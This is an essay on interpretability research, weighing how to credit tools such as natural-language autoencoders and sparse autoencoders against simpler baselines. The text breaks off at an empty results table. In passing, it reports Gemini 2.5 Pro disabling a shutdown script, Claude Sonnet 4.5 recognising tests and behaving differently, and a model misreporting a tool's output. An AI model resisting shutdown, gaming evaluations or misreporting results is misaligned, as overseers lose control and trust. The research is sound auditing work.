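# How to credit interpretability tools that lead researchers to answers simpler methods could later reproduce

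## What it means for a tool to make an answer findable without being needed for it

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. A language model such as Claude or GPT turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. Nobody can read activations directly, so researchers build tools to interpret them. Several of these tools have led people to answers that, once stated, could be confirmed by much simpler methods, such as asking the model a question, searching a dataset, or running an ordinary regression. Researchers disagree about how much credit the tool earns in such cases. The disagreement affects who or what is credited for a result and which tools laboratories keep funding.

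### Claude Opus 4.6 and the Russian replies

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Anthropic mentions in the model's system card, a safety report from February 2026, that outside customers trying early versions had reported occasional language switching. People could notice the problem without any special tool, but nobody knew why it happened.

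One prompt was a message, written entirely in English, from someone in despair at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The checkpoint replied in Russian, and the mention of vodka is the most obvious possible cause.

The researchers examined the prompt with a natural-language autoencoder, or NLA: a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into a few lines of English while the other tries to rebuild the activation from those lines alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that references to Russian showed up in the NLA's text before the word "vodka" had appeared. The system card has the detail word by word. At "next", the tool's output already described a text that opens with Russian, and at "sitting" it described broken English, probably a translation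 from Russian. An internal feature for the concept of Russia, which the researchers had isolated by a different method, also became active at "next". (The system card calls the text-producing tool an activation oracle. It wrote free-form text and answered no questions, though, and the same analysis of the same five transcripts appears in both documents, so it was presumably the NLA or a close forerunner.)

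When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in the NLA text for five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The researchers suspected a fault in training. They guessed that the supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers a model learns to imitate, included foreign prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward a model for picking up faint signs of a user's first language and replying in it. The researchers later found training data matching this description. The February system card includes the early readings, and the paper published in May adds the cause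 in the data.

### The tools

NLAs are a white-box method, meaning one that reads or changes a model's activations or its weights (the numbers learned in training). Black-box methods use only what goes into a model and what comes out. Anyone with a chat window can prompt a model or read its transcripts, whereas white-box work needs access to the model's internals.

The oldest white-box tool here is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text is in Russian. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add while the model runs to push its output towards some concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made one by editing an NLA's text about a half-finished couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting the related words. They then converted both versions back into activations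 and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. If $x$ is the activation, $z$ the list and $\hat{x}$ the activation rebuilt from the list, one common version of training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

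where the first term punishes bad rebuilding and the second punishes long lists. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Somebody, or another model, then has to work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. The "Russia" feature in the Opus 4.6 case came from an SAE.

An NLA uses English text in place of a dictionary. One model, the verbaliser, writes a text $t$ about the activation $h$, and a second, the reconstructor, produces $\hat{h}$ from $t$. Training minimises the average of $\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2$. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations. The objective doesn't require the text to be true, and NLAs do invent details, including quotations that aren't in the prompt.

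Activation oracles in the usual sense are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model has detected that it is being tested. The investigator has to choose the question, just as they have to choose a property to train a probe on. SAEs and NLAs require neither, so people use them when they have something to explain but no hypothesis about it.

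Much of this work happens in auditing, the investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, often just before release. Nobody knows in advance what flaws a real model has, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. *AuditBench* (2026), for instance, is a set of 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, built to measure how much each tool adds to an investigation. *The Model Organism Lottery* investigates the worry that the usual ways of planting a flaw make it unrealistically easy for white-box tools to find.

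### What a search of the data alone would have required

Without an NLA, the simplest search open to Anthropic's researchers would have been to run a language identifier over every prompt and answer in the fine-tuning set and list the pairs whose languages differed. Suitable software was freely available. *CC-Tuning* (2025), a paper on multilingual training, used an off-the-shelf identifier that covers 176 languages to compare prompts with replies. It also linked wrong-language replies in one earlier system to training data whose inputs and outputs were in different languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) had already named the failure "language confusion" and included a benchmark in 15 languages.

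Someone would have had to pick the right dataset and then remove the sound training examples from the resulting list. Many of these pair an English prompt with a Russian answer because the prompt asks for a translation or for a letter to a Russian landlord. Still, neither step looks hard for an engineer who has thought of this approach.

The hard part is thinking of it, although here the symptom is a strong clue, because an English question with a Russian answer nearly describes the faulty data. OpenAI had a similarly informative symptom when its models began to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to rewards for creature metaphors in the training of one optional personality, "Nerdy". Investigators could count how often the word appeared. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced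 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins.

Many symptoms offer no such clue, and general-purpose methods for tracing behaviour to data are a poor substitute. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test of many standard methods, black-box and white-box, on habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. On most behaviours, none of the methods beat choosing documents at random. This is partly because each training example's effect is spread thinly over an enormous number of parameters, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains. An investigator of the Russian replies who hadn't thought of a language mismatch could not have relied on these methods to reveal it.

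There was perhaps another simple way to reach the idea. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked models to identify, from nine options, the native language of people who had written essays in English. The small model Qwen3-8B did better when it read NLA text about its own activations than when it read the essays. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essays, did much better than Qwen3-8B. So an investigator might have pasted the vodka message into a strong model, asked for the writer's native language, and got "Russian" back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the Russian references came before any plausible cue, but a large model may detect cues that people overlook, particularly if the English reads like a stiff translation. The answer would have shown that the text permits the inference, but not that the early checkpoint was making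 it. It might still have served just as well as a lead for someone to check.

The paper reports no investigation without the NLA, whether by language identifier, by questioning a model or by any other method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did search the data, but they don't say what they searched for, how many examples they went through or how long it took. They argue that it is hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool would have produced the same observation. That is a fair point against activation oracles, which need a question, but not against the language identifier. The published record doesn't show whether someone would have thought to run one.

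### Finding an answer and checking it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) connects NLAs to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, or how someone arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, or whether the evidence supports it. For example, a chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to test it by experiment.

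In the Opus 4.6 case, researchers got the lead from the NLA and checked it against the training data. Someone who had never heard of NLAs could open the dataset and confirm that it paired English prompts with Russian answers. Whether those pairs caused the behaviour is a further question. The paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, while Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says NLAs helped researchers discover the data "that caused this". The direct way to establish causation is to remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour fades. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports such a test for a different fault, a model's new willingness to comply with certain harmful requests, which fell significantly after retraining without the flagged examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no retraining, so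 their causal claim is plausible but rests on the fit between the data and the behaviour.

An SAE can also become unnecessary once it has led to a discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss a project that used an SAE to learn which concepts in news headlines correlate with higher engagement. Once the SAE has suggested a concept, anyone can label the headlines for it directly and test the correlation, so, they write, "the activations are no longer needed".

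The check is necessary because leads can be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes an NLA that started its training from entirely implausible statements. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, while 99.3 percent of its statements remained implausible. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and a model reported the result as 491. Early readings showed features related to deception, which raised the question of whether the model meant to deceive. A causal trace of the computation indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and reused it. The features related to deception appeared only after the model had misreported the tool's output.

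A tool's role can also differ between cases. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answer labels, and then used the NLA to investigate.

Šekrst and Geld warn that the advice to treat NLA output as a hypothesis and verify it elsewhere works well for ordinary behaviour, where there is other evidence to check. For a hidden objective, or a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, an auditor has no file to check. In those cases the tool may also have to supply much of the justification, which changes the question of whether it was dispensable.

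### Three meanings of "necessary"

Someone who objects that a tool was not necessary may mean that the conclusion is justified without it. To test this, we can set aside every reading the tool produced and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. The conclusion that the fine-tuning data contained mismatched pairs passes this test. The same investigation also concluded that the checkpoint represented the user as Russian from the first few words, and that conclusion loses its support without the tools' readings. The champagne test shows that the Russian reply did not depend on the word "vodka", but the evidence for what the model represented, and when, is the NLA text and the SAE feature.

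The objection can also mean that people could eventually have found the answer without the tool. Hardly any tool is necessary by this standard. A training set is finite, so a sufficiently patient reader who went through it line by line would find the mismatched pairs. We learn very little about whether a tool was worth having from the fact that the answer could, in principle, have been found without it.

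Whether a tool is needed is best judged at a fixed budget of time, money and attention. Let $p_T(b)$ be the chance that searchers with the tool reach the answer within budget $b$, and $p_0(b)$ the chance that comparable searchers reach it without the tool. The answer is findable in principle without the tool if $p_0(b)$ approaches 1 as $b$ grows. The tool is necessary in practice if, at the budget people actually have, $p_T(b)$ is high and $p_0(b)$ is close to zero. The difference $p_T(b)-p_0(b)$ measures the tool's uplift, which can make the tool well worth using even when it isn't necessary in any sense.

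An audit before release has a deadline and many other oddities to explain, so a tool has to justify the time and compute it takes from that work. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. An NLA then writes about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each activation it reads, which makes it impractical on transcripts beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. A language identifier takes very little compute. For the Russian replies, the only evidence is one success with the tool and no attempts without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did compare auditors with and without NLAs on a model organism, but that was a different search with a different answer.

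### Two senses of credit

Credit can mean acknowledgement for a past result. This depends on what happened, including who or what supplied the lead and whether the researchers would have looked elsewhere without it. By the researchers' account, the hypothesis about the Russian replies came from the NLA, so the NLA deserves acknowledgement even if a script could have produced the same answer. Credit can also mean evidence that a tool merits further investment. This depends on how the tool compares, on problems nobody has solved yet, with whatever else the same money would buy.

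A tool can deserve much credit for a discovery without giving funders much reason to invest more in it. The Russian replies are a single success, chosen for presentation by the tool's own developers, on a problem whose symptom partly revealed its cause, so they should not change a funder's decision much. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this distinction explicitly about SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs with real discoveries, including signs that models represent which entities they know facts about. The team still cut back its SAE research because it considered the technique somewhat useful, but not enough to justify the field's level of investment.

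A tool can also be useful without earning credit for the discovery. Suppose an engineer with a language identifier had found the mismatched pairs an hour before the NLA team reached the same hypothesis. The engineer would get the acknowledgement. But the NLA would still have led the team from a strange transcript to a specific, correct guess about the training data without anyone specifying what to look for. A laboratory that expects its next fault to have a less obvious symptom would therefore have some reason to keep the tool.

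One of the two main views of such cases is that a tool deserves credit only where it beats simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team recommends starting every problem with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more elaborate ones only after those fail. If a simple method could have produced the answer, the elaborate tool has not yet been shown to be useful. The other view is that the tool that found the answer deserves the credit even if a simple method later confirms it, because the simple method starts from the answer researchers were looking for. Peng and colleagues defend a similar position for SAEs. They concede that SAEs may do worse than simple baselines when the concept is known in advance, and recommend using them when it is not.

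## The case for crediting only tools that beat simpler methods

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, is the fullest defence of this view. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It dropped this as its main goal, partly because progress had been disappointing and partly because it had spent much of 2024 improving a tool without finding out whether the tool was useful.

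### Proxy tasks and method minimalism

The team starts with what it calls a North Star, a stepping-stone goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers pick a proxy task that tracks the goal and can be measured on a current model. For this goal, they might take a model that already behaves differently during tests and try to suppress the difference. A proxy is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, someone who thinks they know why a model misbehaves can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it, then try it.

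The team calls its rule of trying simple methods first "method minimalism". These methods include prompting, probing, steering, reading the model's reasoning, and prefill attacks, in which researchers write the opening words of the model's answer ("My secret plan is") and let it continue. The team does not object to complex methods that verifiably work.

Its own example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal and learned that a shutdown would come before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two incompatible instructions came first. They added a line giving shutdown absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. The team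 stopped there, without examining any activations. (The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist even with the added line, so confusion may not explain every case.)

Under this rule, researchers must show that an elaborate tool beats simpler methods before they credit it. If reading the transcript would have given the same answer, the tool's success mostly shows that the problem was easy.

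### A year of improving the wrong score

Researchers train an SAE to rebuild activations from a short list of features, so an obvious score to improve is how accurately it does this for a given length of list. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team found designs with better scores, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let people do with an SAE. A perfect score would have been wonderful but looked unattainable. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, recalls learning little in the first half of 2024.

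The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. One task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported for the team in 2025 that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also require little compute. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

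Simpler methods also outperformed SAEs at unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model, in a 2024 study cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In that study, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the relevant SAE features at set values.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly contributed a much broader test of probing. They collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and recorded an activation at the last token. They trained ordinary probes to answer the question from the raw activation. For the SAE probe, they converted the activation into SAE features, kept the 16 or 128 whose average activity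 differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained the probe on those.

The comparison imitates a practitioner who already has several methods to hand. Let $Q$ be the set of baselines, which here were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. For each dataset the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data,

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in Q}\ \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{val}}(m),$$

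and then measures $\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{test}}(m^*)$ on examples kept aside. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then add the SAE probes to $Q$ and repeat the procedure. Any improvement is what SAEs are worth to someone who keeps all their other methods.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers also tested three conditions where a ready-made vocabulary of concepts should help: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living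 room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences.

These numbers date from February 2025 and cover SAEs released in 2024. Google DeepMind's team mentions one exception from other work, in which SAE classifiers for personal information seemed to do better overall but still did worse on English-only data.

### AxBench and its revisions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering together, on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma-2. For each concept they used a language model to produce training data for the supervised methods, 144 examples in all, half of them containing the concept. One of the simplest of these methods, difference-in-means or DiffMean, takes the average activation over examples with the concept and subtracts the average over examples without it:

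$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h.$$

Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along $w$, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations.

DiffMean averaged an AUC of 0.942 at detecting concepts, against 0.695 for the SAE feature whose published label named the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the SAE reached 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

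For steering, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the instruction ($r$) and its fluency ($f$). The overall score is $3/(1/c+1/r+1/f)$, so a zero on any one rating brings it to zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, DiffMean 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. SAEs did beat directions taken from linear probes, another simple method, which averaged 0.098. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels, which came from an automatic pipeline and tended to describe single words instead of broader ideas.

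Later work partly supports this. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, point out that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not produce that concept in the output. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school". When they amplified a hair feature that had a strong effect on output, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. They therefore amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt, measured how likely its associated words became, and discarded features with little effect. The table compares their results on Gemma-2-9B with the original ones.

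| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, re-run with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Some of the gain came before any filtering, presumably from other differences in set-up. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and relabelled the features by matching each one's activity to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites the SAE then steered about as well as LoRA, though it still fell short of prompting. But the method needs labelled data, and doing without labels was a large part of an SAE's appeal. Researchers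 are still revising how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since the model's developers trained it to follow prompts. That matters to someone studying how models represent concepts, but much less to someone who wants the model to talk about baseball.

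The revisions do expose a weakness in the rule, which is that comparing a tool with baselines also measures the skill of the people using it. A funder who applied the rule to steering in January 2025 would have ranked SAEs below DiffMean. By May, Arad and colleagues had chosen better features from the same family of SAEs, and these scored well above DiffMean.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. By Google DeepMind's account, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for this awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 percent.

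The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda describes such pairs as something like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The researchers run the model on both prompts and take the difference in activations. They also tried steering with SAE features, which did not beat the simple vector, even though a great deal of research had gone into SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier.

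The example supports the rule less clearly than that summary suggests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes another use of SAEs in the same audit. Features related to evaluation, including one for AI safety, became active more often as training went on. This helped to show that the model was becoming more aware of tests, regardless of which method was better at suppressing that awareness. The project also began with a question rather than a proxy task. Google DeepMind's team reports that someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

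The 8 percent may not be due only to stopping Sonnet from mentioning the test. Many vectors did that without bringing out any misbehaviour, and a vector that did bring it out might also have carried a misaligned concept. Google DeepMind's team considers this unlikely but worth checking. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

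### Cost, self-deception and overclaiming

One argument for the rule is that researchers could spend a month trying several quick methods instead of one elaborate one, and would learn sooner if a quick method failed. Google DeepMind's team adds that on real models each extra layer of complexity brings another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs. The argument is strong, but it applies only to decisions about what to fund or try next, not to credit for what a tool has already found. The effort a tool requires also depends on what a laboratory already has. The team accepts that researchers who have trained an elaborate tool and can run it easily should treat it as standard equipment, so the same SAE can be too much work for one group and a sensible first step for another.

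A separate worry is that researchers may deceive themselves. Someone who has spent months on a tool will try many versions of it and perhaps one version of the baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, admits that promising SAE results repeatedly tricked the researchers, then disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". In their paper, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use the whole text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines were also given a sensible way to use it. This is probably the best argument for the rule, because the people reporting the error had good reason to prefer the flattering result.

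Credit for a success becomes overclaiming when it leads others to conclude more than the success supports. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 while responding mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which was a flaw in the data. They then showed that logistic regression could have led to the same conclusion, by running the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. An SAE can therefore reveal such a flaw but isn't necessary for finding it. The researchers ran this test after they already knew about the flaw, which matters for acknowledgement. And in a dataset of grammaticality judgements, where both methods pointed to wrong labels, a single SAE feature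 classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the regression did.

Feature labels make overclaiming even easier. One feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Google DeepMind's team therefore wants researchers to validate findings without relying on interpretability's own concepts. For example, a change in how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than a feature whose label mentions evaluation.

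### What the rule requires of discovery

The same team calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, the search for hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. Both large comparisons above used known concepts, since someone had to write a question or name a concept before either could start.

The team's main example comes from a project it supervised. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucination when they came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about the person or thing being discussed. They looked for a test only after finding these features. By steering with them, they could make a model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions.

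This concession limits what the negative results prove, but it needn't weaken the rule. The rule can apply to discovery as long as the baseline is another way of coming up with hypotheses. Reading Gemini's reasoning was one such way, but using a probe is not, because researchers must already know what to train it on.

The team's position is also narrower than its slogan suggests. It wants baseline comparisons from anyone who claims to have a good method, but a claim to understand a phenomenon has to be backed by a non-trivial prediction that comes true, and how the researchers got the idea matters much less. In another project, researchers noticed that a reasoning model differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait". They then recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance by telling the base model when to backtrack.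 The team sees little need to ask whether another way of comparing the two models would have revealed the same pattern.

By that standard, the finding about known facts is valid without a baseline. But the team values the project more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration. That is a claim about method, and the team's account doesn't mention a comparison with another way of exploring, so the claim is unproven if the team's own rule is applied strictly.

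### Work whose payoff nobody can specify

The main objection to the rule is that it deprives research of support when the benefit is understanding. The ambitious programme never promised quick results. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes what researchers hoped would become possible once they had dealt with superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into overlapping activations. It acknowledges that their longer-term path had often been obscure.

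*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Google DeepMind with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, a practical product. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope showed distant ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to Google DeepMind's advice, since Copernicus's theory gave Galileo something to test, but it is still a reason not to judge a telescope only by its practical uses.

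Richard Ngo, commenting under Google DeepMind's post, argued that planning for impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both can be right if breakthroughs are rare but very valuable.

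Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a more specific benefit. Programmers often look for bugs by printing a few values at a time, and when they switch to a proper debugger they discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Fully understanding a network would help in the same way when researchers can't tell from its behaviour which hypothesis is true, for example about whether it is scheming. That understanding should also outlast current models, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao also wants progress to be measurable. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from researchers' explanations and checks whether the model still performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest of these tests, leaving plenty of room to improve. Google DeepMind's team would rather judge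 ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, having spent a year improving a score without being able to say how useful the score was.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, attacks the compromise between the two camps. It describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a metric. It argues that researchers who use interpretability tools but are judged by the metric take on the extra work of studying internals, compete against black-box methods that don't, and drop whatever fails to win, including work that was teaching them something. Its example is the NLA, which it says fails on both scoreboards because nobody can trace its text to a part of the activation and the text may be invented. This example is weaker than the argument, because in the case of the Russian replies, researchers checked an NLA's guess against the training data and didn't need to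 know which part of the activation had produced it.

Google DeepMind's team agrees with much of what these critics say. It thinks undirected science might well produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to keep doing it, though its members disagree about how much to do. It describes a small Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, that explores freely and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. One of that team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in activation space that might make models harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team accepts that requiring proxy tasks from the start might have ended the project. It thinks the approach works for Lindsey's group because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

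For everyone else, it recommends a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers look for a prediction or task that would validate what they have found. They may continue without one, but only if they deliberately decide to. This protects exploration better than the critics suggest, because a correct prediction is enough and nobody has to beat a baseline. It works less well for a programme like Gao's, where the first useful result may be years away. The remaining dispute is about how many people should work on such programmes. The team believes that too many researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, but admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

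## The case for crediting the tool that found the answer

Peng and colleagues think SAEs did badly in the two large comparisons because both used known concepts. They recommend SAEs for cases where the researcher can't name the concept in advance.

### Known and unknown concepts

When a researcher trains a probe to recognise basketball players, or steers a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept is an input to the task. Other tasks are meant to find a concept. For example, someone with a table of headlines and click rates wants to know what makes people click, and the answer might be surprise. Everybody knows what surprise is, but Peng and colleagues call such a concept unknown, meaning only that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

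They sort the published results by whether researchers knew the concept in advance. SAEs lost to simpler methods at detection, steering and unlearning, which all require the researcher to specify a concept. SAEs succeeded at generating hypotheses about data and in Anthropic's work on how a model carries out a task. When a model added 36 and 59, for instance, researchers found one active feature for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, and another for sums ending in 5. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for either.

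Peng and colleagues offer several reasons for the pattern. An SAE's rebuilt activation contains less information than the original, so a classifier that reads the original has an advantage. For discovery, the researcher needs a list of candidate concepts short enough to search and rich enough to contain the answer, and an SAE supplies one. Errors also matter less in discovery. If a protest feature misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too, but this doesn't matter to a researcher who uses the feature only as a lead, because the later test uses fresh labels.

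The point about errors is the most convincing because it explains how the same flawed tool can be bad at one job and good at another. The point about information is weaker than it looks, since any information an SAE loses is also unavailable for discovery.

### Headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

The fullest positive study is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The same five people wrote the position paper, so its sorting of the evidence relies heavily on their own work.

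The researchers used three datasets. The first came from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. The researchers paired the most and least clicked headlines from each experiment, which gave them 8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 for the final test. The second dataset was 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third was 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the 2005–2007 US Congress, labelled by party.

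Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps. It first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text's meaning, and trains an SAE on the embeddings. For the speeches, the dictionary had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active in any one excerpt. The second step is a regression that predicts the target $y$ (the star rating, say) from the matrix of feature activations $Z$ by minimising

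$$\frac{1}{N}\|y-Z\theta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\theta\|_1.$$

The second term pushes coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjusted $\lambda$ until 20 features were left. In the third step, a language model reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then proposes a concept that tells them apart. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the proposal that best matches the feature's behaviour on other texts.

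They also proved that a good label inherits a feature's predictive power. Let $Z$ now indicate whether a single feature is active in a text, and $\hat Z$ whether the text contains the labelled concept. The separation score $S(\hat Z)=|E[Y\mid\hat Z=1]-E[Y\mid\hat Z=0]|$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the concept. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

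Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.20, its label has precision and recall of 0.9, and both feature and concept occur in 5 percent of texts. The right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the concept's own score is at least about 0.095. Researchers can therefore search among features, which takes little compute, and still get a concept they can test without the SAE.

For the test, another language model labelled the held-out texts for all 20 concepts. The researchers then counted how many concepts were significant in a single regression that included all 20, using a strict threshold to account for multiple tests. The baselines were three other methods of producing hypotheses, so this comparison meets the demand that a discovery tool be tested against other discovery methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network on the target and uses a language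 model to label its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then prompts it again with the examples those hypotheses got wrong.

| Method | Headlines: significant (AUC) | Yelp: significant ($R^2$) | Congress: significant (AUC) | Total of 60 | Cost and time on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
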